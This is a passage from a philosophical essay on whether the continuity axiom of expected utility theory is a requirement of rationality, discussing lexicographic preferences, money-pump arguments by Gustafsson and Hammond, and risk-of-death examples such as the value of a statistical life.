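The other theorem assumes very little continuity. Its continuity condition is that, for any two outcomes better than the worst one, the agent is indifferent between some pair of lotteries over these three outcomes, where one lottery gives a higher chance of the first outcome and the other gives a higher chance of the second. Solvability implies this condition, and the condition is enough for expected utility when combined with two parts of independence. The first is that mixing two lotteries with the worst outcome in the same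 proportion does not change how the agent ranks them. The second is that a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them, or equal to both if the agent is indifferent between them. The person with the candy bars violates the continuity condition, because for them any increase in the chance of death, however small, outweighs any increase in the chance of a second bar.

Bauch (2025), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, replaces continuity with the assumption that the agent is indifferent between enough lotteries. With three outcomes, an agent who satisfies independence (in the "if and only if" form) and is indifferent between at least one pair of different lotteries must maximise expected utility. We can picture these lotteries as points in a triangle. Independence makes the agent indifferent between all the lotteries on the straight line through the pair, and between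 all the lotteries on any parallel line. These lines fill the triangle, so the agent's preferences depend only on how far across the lines a lottery lies, which a single utility scale can measure.

With more outcomes, Bauch's condition requires more than a single indifference. If the possible outcomes are ruin and wealth of 2, 3 or 4, the lotteries form a tetrahedron, and the condition requires three indifferent lotteries that do not lie on one line. The investor who puts avoiding ruin first is indifferent between a wealth of 3 for certain and an even chance of 2 or 4, but has no such trio. This investor is indifferent between lotteries only if they have the same chance of ruin and the same expected score on the second scale, and lotteries that match in both ways all lie on one line. Each extra utility scale removes one dimension of indifference in this way.

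Bauch describes the condition as a willingness to make trade-offs, which is a better description than smoothness. Independence already imposes so much regularity that continuity need only add that the agent trades every good against every other at some rate. The theorem gives no reason why a rational agent must do so.

### Continuity and completeness

Continuity can rule out gaps in an agent's preferences, so it is not always a merely technical condition. Schmeidler (1971) considered transitive preferences over a connected set of options, with at least one strict preference. Suppose that for every Y, the options at least as good as Y and the options at most as good as Y each form a closed set (one that contains all its limits), while the options strictly better and strictly worse than Y each form an open set (one whose complement is closed). Schmeidler proved that the agent can then compare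 any two options. If preferences are complete, the closed and open conditions are equivalent, because any option that is not at least as good as Y is worse than Y. If preferences have gaps, such an option may instead be incomparable with Y, so the two conditions are separate demands. Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, showed that the topology in the theorem is not independent of the preferences, and restated the result using only the topology that the preferences generate.

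Dubra (2010) proved in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk* that, for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, any two of mixture continuity, the Archimedean condition and completeness imply the third. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and include at least one strict preference. Dubra's Archimedean condition is slightly stronger than the usual one. It requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, then for every Z, even one the agent can't compare with Y, some lottery on X and Z is better than Y.

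An example shows why the two continuity conditions leave no room for gaps. Someone judges jobs by pay and by how meaningful they are, and has no rate of exchange between the two:

| Job | Pay | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 4 |
| D | 60 | 6 |

Suppose this person prefers one lottery to another when its expected score is at least as high on both counts and higher on one. They prefer A to B and B to C. But any chance of C brings a lottery's expected meaning below 5, so they prefer no mixture of A and C to B, which violates the Archimedean version. Suppose instead that they prefer one lottery to another only when its expected score is higher on both counts. The lottery pD + (1−p)A has expected pay of 60 and expected meaning of 5 + p, so they prefer it to B whenever p is above 0. When p is 0, the lottery is just job A, which beats B only on pay, so they have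 no preference and mixture continuity fails.

The violations arise because the person has no view about how much pay makes up for a loss of meaning, not because either way of judging jobs treats anything as infinitely important. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık, 2018) proves a stronger result without assuming independence. Given a weak consistency condition, the Archimedean and mixture versions together imply both completeness and full transitivity.

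So anyone who holds that rational preferences can be incomplete, as many philosophers do, cannot also hold that rationality requires both of Dubra's continuity conditions along with independence. The obvious response is to apply continuity only to agents who can already compare the lotteries in question. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) helps to show that the exact formulation makes little difference for these agents. Given a strong form of independence, mixture continuity is equivalent to versions that let both sides of the comparison vary, even when preferences are incomplete.

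### Jumps in the value of money

Topological continuity depends on which lotteries count as close together. With a fixed, finite list of outcomes, two lotteries are close when they give each outcome nearly the same probability. When the outcomes are sums of money, economists often also count two lotteries as close when their prizes are nearly the same, which makes the axiom much more restrictive.

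Suppose a patient needs an operation that costs $10,000 and cares only about being able to pay for it. The patient maximises expected utility, with a utility of 1 for $10,000 or more and 0 for anything less. This patient prefers an even chance of $10,000 or nothing to any smaller sum for certain, however close to $10,000, but prefers $10,000 for certain to the gamble. These preferences violate topological continuity, but they satisfy the Archimedean version because the patient maximises expected utility.

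Spinu and Wakker (2012), in *Expected Utility without Continuity*, explain that this kind of continuity forces the utility function to be continuous. They generalise a result by Freddy Delbaen, Samuel Drapeau and Michael Kupper, who did not consider this constraint normative and derived expected utility without it. Spinu and Wakker still keep an Archimedean condition. They also deny that continuity is "merely technical", partly because it is hard to tell what it adds to observable behaviour once other axioms are in place.

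### Does monotone continuity ignore catastrophes?

Monotone continuity applies to acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, rather than to lotteries with given probabilities. Kenneth Arrow adopted it and credited it to C. Villegas, who published it in 1964. Suppose someone flips a coin until it first lands heads. The events "more than one flip", "more than two flips" and so on form a sequence in which each event contains the next, and every finite number of flips is eventually ruled out. Arrow called such a sequence vanishing, and events far along it "'small' by any reasonable standards". If an agent prefers one act to another, then for any outcome, however bad, monotone continuity requires the preference to stay the same when that outcome replaces either act's result on a late enough event in the sequence.

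The condition excludes two different agents. One is the person with the candy bars, who refuses, however large n is, to swap one bar for two if death follows whenever the coin takes more than n flips. The other has ordinary values but strange beliefs, and thinks the coin has at least a one in ten chance of taking more than n flips, however large n is. Such probabilities are finitely but not countably additive, which means they add up correctly over finitely many events but not over infinite sequences of them. The Archimedean version applies to lotteries whose probabilities are given, so it does not constrain these beliefs.

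In *The topology of fear*, Chichilnisky (2009) objects that monotone continuity makes agents insensitive to rare catastrophes. She calls a ranking insensitive to rare events if, for any two acts, there is a probability threshold such that changing the acts on any event less likely than the threshold never alters which one ranks higher. She proves that monotone continuity is equivalent to this property when utilities are bounded. Since expected utility theory has the property, she concludes that its notion of rationality is too narrow and proposes adding a component that can respond strongly to extreme events, however rare.

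The theorem supports a weaker complaint than the word "insensitive" suggests, because the threshold can be different for each pair of acts. In the earlier example, where the disaster was worth minus one billion, an expected utility maximiser would give up the better option once the chance of disaster was little more than one in a billion. A smaller chance would be enough if the options were closer in value, so for any given probability of disaster, some pair of options is close enough for that risk to decide between them. The bound on utility also matters, because without it there could be, for any tiny probability, an outcome bad enough to reverse the preference (which leads to separate problems about enormous payoffs). Expected utility theory rules out refusing a real gain at every probability of disaster, however small, so Chichilnisky's objection amounts to the familiar one about candy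 bars and death.

Her alternative also responds to rare events in a peculiar way. It combines expected utility with a purely finitely additive part. In the coin example, this part might give a weight of one-tenth to "more than n flips" for every n. Suppose a disaster happens if the first head takes more than thirty flips. The agent would treat it as having at least a one-in-ten chance, although the real chance is about one in a billion. A disaster that happens if the first head comes on exactly the thirtieth flip is about as unlikely, but it would get no extra weight. Someone who fears catastrophes has no reason to distinguish between these cases.

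Chichilnisky also appeals to experiments in which people depart from expected utility, and to evidence that extreme fear changes how the brain makes decisions. These findings are a reason to want a different theory of how people behave, but they don't show that rational people should behave that way.

### Which versions could be norms?

The example of the patient who needs $10,000 is a good reason not to treat topological continuity over money as a norm. The patient has a clear goal and pursues it sensibly, and no adviser would tell them to value $9,999.99 almost as much as $10,000. Topological continuity is useful because it guarantees a continuous utility function, which is mathematically convenient.

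Mixture continuity has a better claim to be a requirement of rationality, but mostly because of other axioms. Armstrong's agent violates it, but strict independence describes that agent's fault more directly. Someone who prefers one job to another only when it is better on both counts also violates it, though this cautious way of comparing things seems perfectly reasonable. Solvability requires exact indifference, which may be unavailable for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the three-level agent satisfies it despite treating every chance short of certainty alike. Monotone continuity combines a requirement on values with a requirement on beliefs, and one could accept either without the other.

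The Archimedean version, restricted to agents who can compare the lotteries involved, is the most plausible candidate for a requirement of rationality. It doesn't require exact indifference or a smooth utility function. Given the other axioms, an agent can violate it only by refusing every risk of some outcome, however small, or by taking every chance of one, however small. One could weaken it further to cover only outcomes of similar value.

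## Can an agent that violates continuity be led into a sure loss?

If an agent satisfies the other three axioms, knows in advance which offers it will receive, and looks ahead, no finite series of offers can lead it into a sure loss. Gustafsson therefore cannot defend continuity the way he defends the other axioms, and relies instead on cases in which the agent's loss is only almost certain.

### How a money pump works

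Gustafsson introduces the method with a story about a corrupt dean in 1955. The dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little pay, but prefers C to A because C pays so much more. Starting with A, the candidate gives the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to get A back, ending up with the original contract and $60 less.

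A candidate who knew which offers were coming could avoid this by backward induction, which means working out what one would choose at the last offer, using that answer to decide on the offer before it, and so on back to the first. The candidate would see that accepting B leads to paying for A, and would stop at C.

The dean can get around this by changing the order of the offers. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate holds A, and the dean first offers to go away for a small payment. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and if they refuse again, to swap A for C. The candidate knows all this in advance. They would accept the last offer, since they prefer C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave them with C, and since they prefer B to C, they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave them with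 B. They prefer A minus a small payment to B, so they pay, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson calls A minus a small payment a souring of A, meaning a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. The pump works only if some payment is small enough that the candidate still prefers A minus that payment to B. Gustafsson therefore assumes that whenever an agent prefers X to Y, some souring of X is worse than X but still better than Y. He calls this Unidimensional Continuity of Preference.

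Despite the name, this assumption is much weaker than the continuity axiom, because it concerns small amounts of a single good rather than small probabilities. A lexicographic agent can satisfy it. The investor who puts avoiding ruin first prefers wealth of 3 to wealth of 2 and ranks 2.99 between them. The investor also ranks 2.99 between 3 and ruin, because losing 0.01 does not cause ruin. So the pumps for the other axioms do not tacitly assume continuity, and someone who rejects continuity can accept them all.

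The assumption can fail for someone who cares only about things that come in whole units, such as coins of the smallest denomination. Here Gustafsson suggests replacing the certain payment with a chance of paying. The agent must then tolerate some small probability of a loss, a requirement closer to the continuity axiom. Lexicographic agents can satisfy this version too, if some available loss does not matter infinitely more to them than the difference between X and Y.

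### Why it fails against a lexicographic agent

Suppose an agent faces a finite decision tree that it knows in advance. The tree has points where the agent chooses, points where chance decides with known positive probabilities, and end points with outcomes. A plan specifies a choice at every choice point, so each plan gives a lottery over outcomes. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence in its strong form, and the agent uses backward induction, then it ranks the plan it follows at least as high as every other plan available at the start.

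We prove this by working backwards from the end points, where the agent has nothing left to choose. For any earlier point, we assume we have already shown that the agent would follow a best plan from each point immediately after it.

If the agent has to choose at this point, each option leads to a part of the tree where it would follow a best plan. By completeness and transitivity, one of these plans is at least as good as all the others, and the agent picks the option that leads to it. Any other plan starts with one of the same options, so it is no better than the best plan following that option, and therefore no better than the plan the agent follows.

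Suppose chance decides at this point, leading to one branch with probability p and to another otherwise. The agent's plan gives pL + (1−p)M, where L and M are the lotteries it gets on the two branches. A rival plan gives pL′ + (1−p)M′. We already know that L is at least as good as L′, and M at least as good as M′. By independence, pL + (1−p)M is at least as good as pL′ + (1−p)M, which in turn is at least as good as pL′ + (1−p)M′. By transitivity, the agent's plan is at least as good as the rival. With more than two branches, we replace the lotteries one branch at a time. Because the tree is finite, the argument eventually reaches the starting point.

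Now suppose an exploiter had succeeded. The agent would have followed a plan whose lottery was a souring of one available under another plan. Since an agent prefers a lottery to a souring of it, it would rank the other plan above the one it followed, which we have just shown to be impossible.

The proof does not use continuity, and every lexicographic agent satisfies its assumptions, including the person who won't risk death for a second candy bar. A common reply to money pumps is that a resolute agent could escape them by adopting a plan and sticking to it, even if it later preferred to deviate. Lexicographic agents don't need to be resolute, because a plan they rank highest at the start is still among the best at every choice point they reach.

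The proof needs the strong form of independence, so it does not apply to the person described earlier, who always puts minimising the risk of death first and cares about a second candy bar only when death is possible. Suppose a chance event kills them with probability one in a thousand and otherwise lets them choose between one bar and two. Before the event, they prefer the plan of taking two. If they survive, death is no longer possible, so they are indifferent and may take one. They violate strong independence because they are indifferent between one bar and two, but not when each is mixed with the same chance of death.

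Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, proves a more general result. He calls preferences "prerational" if some way of behaving avoids, in every finite decision tree, consequences that the agent could have recognised in advance as mistakes. In an example he takes from Savage, a car costs $2,134.56 without a radio and $2,228.41 with one, and the buyer nearly adds the radio because the extra cost looks small next to the price of the car. He then sees that this would be a mistake, since he would never pay $93.85 to put a radio in a car that was already his.

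Hammond shows that preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a form of Savage's sure-thing principle, a similar condition for events without given probabilities. He describes an agent with three possible outcomes who minimises the probability of the worst and breaks ties by maximising the probability of the best. This agent's preferences meet these conditions but violate continuity. If the outcomes are two candy bars, one candy bar and death, this agent is the person from the standard counterexample.

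These results show that, in a finite tree, a money pump that guaranteed a loss to an agent who violates continuity would have to rely on a violation of some other axiom or on a failure to look ahead. Gustafsson's claim for continuity is weaker than a sure loss, but a common summary of the literature overlooks this. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes money-pump arguments as attempts to show that violating an axiom leaves an agent open to a sure loss, and writes that there are such arguments for all four axioms, citing Gustafsson.

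Infinite decision trees are harder to assess, but they also raise problems for orthodox agents. In one of Gustafsson's cases, an exploiter makes an infinite series of offers. Each offer adds to the agent's money, but an agent who accepts them all must return everything and pay a penalty. Anyone who prefers more money to less seems to have a reason to accept each offer. Gustafsson argues that a far-sighted agent would not accept them all. Even if he were wrong, the case would count no more against lexicographic agents than against agents who satisfy continuity.

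### An agent that always looks at the worst case

Gustafsson gives a more extreme example of an agent who violates continuity without being open to a sure loss. He calls the rule it follows stochastic leximin and credits the point to Kowalczyk (2020). The agent compares two lotteries by their chances of the worst possible outcome, and prefers whichever has the lower chance. If the chances are equal, it compares the chances of the next-worst outcome, and so on up the list. (Gustafsson's printed definition favours the lottery with the greater chance at the first difference. This must be a slip, because it would rank certain death above a certain candy bar.)

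The person with the candy bars refuses every risk of one particular outcome, while the leximin agent refuses every risk of an outcome worse than the one it could have for certain. If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers Y to every lottery that gives Z a positive probability, so it violates continuity for any three outcomes that it ranks differently.

This agent still satisfies the other axioms. If there are n levels of outcome, we can represent its preferences with n − 1 utility scales, one for each level except the best. Each scale assigns −1 to outcomes at its level and 0 to all others. The no-sure-loss proof therefore applies.

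The rule looks strange when applied to money. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays $98 with a probability of one in a trillion and $100 otherwise, and someone offers to exchange it for a certain $99. The agent accepts, because the ticket has some chance of paying $98 and the sure $99 has none. The trade almost certainly leaves the agent a dollar worse off, and its only benefit is to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting $98 instead of $99. Because of that chance, the loss is not sure, so an argument for continuity that relied on sure losses would not rule out the trade. Gustafsson therefore needs a different principle.

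### The Lexi-Optimist and Lexi-Pessimist Pumps

Gustafsson constructs one pump for agents who chase every chance of some outcome and another for agents who refuse every risk of one.

The Lexi-Optimist Pump applies to an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and who prefers the gamble pX + (1−p)Z to Y however small the probability p of X, as long as p is above 0.

1. Since the agent prefers Y to Z, it should still prefer Y if Z became very slightly better. (Gustafsson assumes this as a counterpart to his condition about sourings.) Suppose that adding $10 to Z is a small enough improvement.
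2. The agent prefers every lottery on X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to Z with an extra $10. By transitivity, it prefers every lottery on X and Z to Z with an extra $10.
3. Let the agent start with Z and an extra $10. For $10, an exploiter offers a ticket that gives the agent X with probability q and leaves it with Z otherwise. By step 2, the agent buys the ticket, however small q is.

The middle outcome Y keeps the price fixed, though it is not part of the trade. Every lottery on X and Z is better than Y, and Y is better than Z by at least $10, so the agent will pay $10 at every probability. Without something between the lotteries and Z, the agent might pay less and less as its chance of X shrank, as an orthodox agent would.

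The Lexi-Pessimist Pump applies to an agent that refuses any risk of Z, and so prefers Y to pX + (1−p)Z for every p below 1. Since the agent prefers X to Y, it should still prefer X minus some small amount, say $10, to Y. By transitivity, it prefers X minus $10 to every lottery that carries some risk of Z. Suppose the agent starts with a lottery that gives X with probability q, very close to 1, and Z otherwise. It will pay $10 to get X for certain, no matter how close q is to 1, even though it would almost certainly have got X without paying.

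Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms rely on his Principle of Unexploitability. Under this principle, if an agent knows what decision problem it faces and could get X by refusing all of an exploiter's offers, it must not follow a plan that gives it a souring of X instead. Lexicographic agents never violate this principle, as the no-sure-loss proof shows. Gustafsson replaces it with the Principle of Limit Unexploitability, which also forbids following a plan that is arbitrarily likely to leave the agent with X minus some fixed amount.

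Gustafsson calls the result "almost a money-pump argument" because the agent gets something for its $10. In the first pump it gains a chance of X, and in the second it removes a risk of Z. The exploiter takes on a small chance of having to provide X or of being left with Z. As q approaches its limit, the trade gets arbitrarily close to paying for nothing but never reaches that point. Gustafsson grants that the new principle may be less plausible than the original, though he still finds it compelling.

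### How small a chance is worth ten dollars?

Suppose a lexicographic agent pays $10 for a one-in-a-billion chance of X. This looks like a foolish purchase, but an orthodox agent who values X at $100 billion would make it too. If each dollar matters equally to this agent, the chance is worth $100 to it, ten times the price. It stops buying only when the chance falls below one in ten billion. An orthodox agent who values X a thousand times more stops later still:

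| Chance of X | Worth to an agent who values X at $100 billion | Worth to an agent who values X at $100 trillion | Lexicographic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | $100: buys | $100,000: buys | Buys |
| One in ten billion | $10: indifferent | $10,000: buys | Buys |
| One in a trillion | $0.10: refuses | $100: buys | Buys |
| One in a hundred trillion | $0.001: refuses | $1: refuses | Buys |

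For every purchase in the table, some orthodox agent would make it too. Even in the last row, an orthodox agent who valued X at more than a quadrillion dollars would buy. The same holds for any finite list of purchases, because if q is the smallest chance on the list, any orthodox agent who values X at more than 10/q dollars would make every purchase on it. The lexicographic agent differs from these agents only in that it would keep buying however small the chance became.

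The trade looks like exploitation because someone could sell a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of X to each of a million lexicographic agents for $10 apiece. The seller would collect $10 million and have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of ever having to provide X. But the same scheme would work on orthodox agents who valued X at more than ten quadrillion dollars, and Gustafsson would not call them irrational for buying.

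This makes the limit principle hard to apply. In any particular decision tree, q is a fixed number, so no lottery in the tree is "arbitrarily likely" to give a particular result. An agent can violate the principle only through what it would do across an infinite series of trees. Yet Gustafsson's argument also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force the agent, in some possible situation, to violate a requirement of rationality. The Upfront Money Pump is such a situation for cyclic preferences. The Lexi Pumps do not provide one, because in each situation they describe, some orthodox agent would make the same choice.

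One could repair the argument by requiring, across the whole series, that there be no fixed amount the agent would pay at every value of q. This condition is clear and singles out the lexicographic agent, but it no longer resembles the rule against paying for what one could keep for free. It is now about how an agent's willingness to pay must change as probabilities change, which is also what the continuity axiom is about.

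The repaired principle and the axiom are nearly the same condition. Gustafsson argues that an agent who satisfies the other axioms and his assumptions about small gains and losses can obey the principle only by satisfying continuity. Conversely, anyone who satisfies all four axioms maximises expected utility, and so stops paying a fixed price once the resulting change in the probabilities is small enough. This near-equivalence alone does not discredit the argument, because the premises of a valid argument always imply its conclusion. The argument's force depends on whether the principle appeals to people who doubt continuity.

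### Does the agent lose by its own standards?

The candidate in the dean's office ends up with A minus a payment, despite preferring A, which was available for free. The result is worse by the candidate's own preferences, so we need no outside standard to see that something has gone wrong. By contrast, the buyer in the Lexi-Optimist Pump ends up with a lottery that it ranks above what it started with, and would still rank higher after a year's thought. The buyer may be disappointed if X does not come up, but so may someone who buys insurance and never makes a claim.

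The limit principle seems appealing because we think that if a certain loss is irrational, an almost certain loss must be too. But this assumes that what is true at the limit must be true close to it. Lexicographic agents pay nothing when the chance of X is exactly zero and $10 when it is one in a trillion, and they can justify the difference by pointing out that X is possible only in the second case. Anyone who says this difference is too small to matter is asserting continuity.

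Gustafsson considers the objection that the purchase is not clearly irrational if the agent prefers X to Z by an infinite amount. He finds such behaviour fanatical but grants that infinite differences might justify it. He concludes that the argument seems compelling for agents who have no "rationally allowed" infinite differences in their preferences.

That restriction threatens to make the argument circular. For a lexicographic agent, any difference on the first utility scale outweighs every difference on the second. If lotteries determine how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another, this is what it means to have an infinite difference in preference. The agents without such differences are then the ones who already satisfy continuity. The phrase "rationally allowed" does not remove the circularity, because the argument was supposed to settle whether rationality allows infinite differences.

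We can escape the circle by measuring strength of preference by something other than lotteries, such as how much the agent judges each outcome to matter. The leximin agent is then open to criticism, and this is where the limit principle is most convincing. Hardly anyone thinks that the difference between $98 and $99 matters infinitely more than the difference between $99 and $100. Someone who says that these differences matter about equally, but who gives up a dollar to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing two, is not gambling in line with their own judgements.

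But this defence requires a theory of strength of preference, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not supply, since utility in the theorem comes entirely from how the agent ranks lotteries. It also requires a reason why people's gambling should follow their judgements about strength of preference so closely. It would not count against the person with the candy bars if they sincerely judged that no quantity of candy matters as much as staying alive. At most, the argument would then show that people should not gamble as if a difference were infinite when they think it is finite.

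### Hammond's continuous behaviour

Hammond's argument for continuity, which Gustafsson's pumps resemble, starts from continuity of behaviour and does not use the idea of exploitation at all. Hammond's approach, which he first set out in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), is to state conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees and derive the axioms from them. In a later account, Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, uses three conditions:

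- The agent has at least one acceptable option at every choice point of every possible finite tree.
- What is acceptable at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree that still lies ahead.
- If two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both, even if the trees have different shapes.

Hammond proves that an agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it followed a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. He points out that the conditions imply nothing further, because any such ranking is compatible with them, and he gives a lexicographic ranking of three outcomes as an example.

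To exclude rankings like this one, he adds a fourth condition. It concerns a series of trees that differ only in the probabilities at their chance points, with these probabilities approaching those of a final tree. All the probabilities, including the final tree's, are positive. If an option is acceptable in every tree from some point in the series onward, it must also be acceptable in the final tree. With this addition, the agent must maximise expected utility.

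The investor who puts avoiding ruin first violates the fourth condition. Suppose one option gives a 1 per cent chance of ruin and wealth of 3 otherwise, while a second gives a slightly higher chance of ruin and wealth of 100 otherwise. As the second option's chance of ruin falls towards 1 per cent, the investor keeps choosing the first, because the second is still more likely to lead to ruin. When the chances are equal, the investor considers wealth and will accept only the second option, even though the first was acceptable at every earlier step.

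Hammond argues at length for his third condition and describes the second as almost a tautology, but he says much less in support of the fourth, which he calls "minor but necessary". It is necessary for deriving expected utility theory, but this does not give the investor a reason to obey it. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond keeps the condition for trees with ordinary probabilities because he means his theory to extend the standard one. He also allows infinitely small probabilities, which lead agents to compare options lexicographically, so he cannot think lexicographic comparison is always a mistake. But in that paper the order of priority reflects how likely outcomes are, not how much the agent cares about them.

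Uncertainty about probabilities provides the missing reason only for someone who already thinks that enough wealth would make up for a small enough increase in the chance of ruin. Nobody knows the chance of ruin exactly, and the investor's choice can depend on a difference of one in a trillion. Orthodox agents also switch between options at exact thresholds, but close to a threshold they lose very little by choosing wrongly. If the chances of ruin are really equal, and the investor chooses the first option because of a tiny error in estimating them, the mistake costs 97 units of wealth whenever ruin does not occur. But the investor would rather give up the 97 units than accept even a slightly greater chance of ruin.

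## Does risking death for small gains show that continuity is right?

The most common defence of continuity appeals to how people actually behave. The person in the standard counterexample won't take any risk of death for a second candy bar, but almost everyone takes some risk of death for small gains. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, describes someone who crosses a street, realises that they dropped a £5 note on the other side, and goes back for it, even though a car might kill them on the way. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, mention people who cross heavy traffic to hunt for a bargain, or who don't bother to put on a safety belt when they drive.

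Let Y be the person's life as it is, X the same life with an extra £5, and Z death. Going back for the note means choosing pX + (1−p)Z over Y, with p just below 1. The same person would not go back if death were almost certain. So some lotteries on X and Z are better than Y and others are worse, as continuity requires.

A related defence, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz trace to Michael Resnik's 1987 textbook, relies on judgement rather than behaviour. It holds that risking a great loss for a small gain may well be reasonable if the risk is small enough, say one in 10^1000.

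### The price of a small risk

Economists measure choices like these with the "value of a statistical life", the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If each of a million people would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is $10 million. Governments use the figure to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has raised it from $9.1 million for 2012 to keep up with prices and real incomes.

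At the official figure of $14.2 million per death, a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $14.20. Someone who used that figure would take the risk for $20 but not for $5. They would go back for a five-dollar bill only if the risk of death were below about one in 2.8 million.

The price also tells us how much worse the loss is than the gain is good. If p* is the probability of X at which the person is indifferent between Y and the gamble, the earlier formula for the cut-off implies that

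(u(Y) − u(Z)) / (u(X) − u(Y)) = p* / (1 − p*).

When the risk of death at the cut-off is one in a million, this ratio is 999,999. A person just willing to take that risk for $14.20 therefore treats losing their life as about a million times as bad as gaining $14.20 is good. A lexicographic agent who put survival first would have no finite ratio.

This doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for $14.2 million. The statistician Andrew Gelman begins a classroom exercise by asking students how much money they would accept to be killed, and they generally answer that no amount is enough. An expected utility maximiser can give the same answer, because they couldn't use the money once dead. Continuity requires only that they accept some risk of death, short of certainty, for the money.

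Gelman (2010), in *Normative vs. descriptive*, then asks the students about air bags. By his figures, an American had about a one in 700 chance of dying in a car crash over ten years, and an air bag might halve it. Anyone who decides an air bag isn't worth $1,000 therefore values their life at less than about $1.4 million. He thinks the exercise shows students that they put money and lives on a common scale, "whether they like it or not".

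One of the students, Julie, preferred her current situation to a gamble with a one in 100,000 chance of death and $10,000 otherwise. At the department's current value, that risk would cost $142, so she was turning down about seventy times the official price. A classmate pointed out that the chance of dying in a car crash in any three weeks was roughly the same. Julie drove less than average and never drove drunk, so Gelman suggests that six months of driving might carry that risk for her. If six months of driving was worth less than $10,000 to her, she was already accepting the same risk for a smaller benefit than the gamble offered.

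Gelman values the axiom because it lets people confront inconsistencies of this kind. But Julie could remove the inconsistency either by taking the $10,000 or by giving up driving. Someone who put survival above everything else would tell her to give up driving, if that made her safer. She has to change something, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether she should change it to fit continuity.

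### What the behaviour shows

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the question is whether people who refuse such risks are unreasonable. People who cross the road for a bargain show that they don't rank survival lexically above everything else, but it doesn't follow that someone who did would be irrational. The same goes for Resnik's point, since it can be reasonable to take a risk of one in 10^1000 even if it isn't unreasonable to refuse it.

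This reply is correct, but the behaviour still weakens the case against continuity. The candy-bar example is persuasive because many people who hear it think they would refuse too. If those people cross busy roads for small gains, many of them are probably wrong about their preferences, and their first reaction is poor evidence that refusing is reasonable. An opponent of continuity would do better to rely on people who have seen the numbers, thought about the roads they cross, and still want to refuse.

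Stefánsson adds that the possibility of being killed may not even occur to people when they turn back for the note. In that case they are choosing between having £5 and not having it, and their choice is no evidence of how they would rank a gamble with death as a possible outcome. This is plausible for absent-minded pedestrians, but less so for some other choices that economists study. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) lists job choices and consumer purchases among the decisions in which safety is a significant factor, and someone deciding whether to pay for an air bag has almost certainly thought about crashes.

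The textbook example also differs from real life, because the person with the candy bars can have one bar and certain survival, whereas nobody who decides against crossing the road is certain to survive the day. Staying at home has risks too, so real choices are always between a larger and a smaller chance of death. This seems to help the opponent of continuity, because a person might accept small increases in a risk they already face and still refuse to give up certain survival.

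Independence, which lexicographic agents satisfy, rules this out. Suppose that the person has a probability r of dying today whatever they do, and that crossing the road matters only if they would otherwise survive. Staying put gives (1−r)Y + rZ. Crossing gives (1−r)(pX + (1−p)Z) + rZ. These are Y and the original gamble, each mixed with the same chance of death. Under the strong form of independence, the person prefers crossing exactly when they prefer the gamble to a certain Y. The absence of certainty in real life therefore makes a difference only to people who reject independence, perhaps because they give special weight to certainty.

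Background risk is a bigger problem for the version of the objection that Eilon Solan, whose blog post Gelman was answering, presents to his students. Solan gives death a utility of minus infinity. Since every option carries some risk of death, every option would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the theory could not rank looking both ways above crossing blindfolded. A lexicographic agent can rank them because it compares the chances of death directly.

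The evidence from behaviour is also limited to the outcomes that people risk. Continuity applies to all outcomes, and someone who will risk their own life for £5 might refuse every risk of something worse. Stefánsson imagines a social planner who could exchange a fantastic future for a gamble. If the gamble succeeds, one person gets an extra minute of happy life, and if it fails, there is an existential catastrophe, such as the extinction of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe, and a planner who followed it would refuse the gamble at any odds. The same planner could consistently cross a road to collect £5, provided that a traffic accident would not affect the chance of a catastrophe.

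### Ten thousand small gambles

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also discuss a stronger argument, which they credit to Magnus Jiborn. Someone who repeatedly turns down small gains to avoid microscopic risks may forgo a very large gain in the long run, even though the risks might still add up to very little. Suppose a person receives 10,000 offers, each paying $1 and carrying a one-in-a-billion risk of death. By refusing them all, the person forgoes $10,000 to avoid a total risk of about one in 100,000, and can no longer say that the gain is trivial.

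These are the terms that Julie rejected, split into instalments. At the department's value of a statistical life, each one-in-a-billion risk of death is valued at about 1.4 cents, so a dollar is generous compensation. The argument doesn't imply that people should accept such offers indefinitely. Accepting a million of them would bring in $1 million at a total risk of about one in 1,000, but anyone who tried to accept a billion would have a 63 per cent chance of dying.

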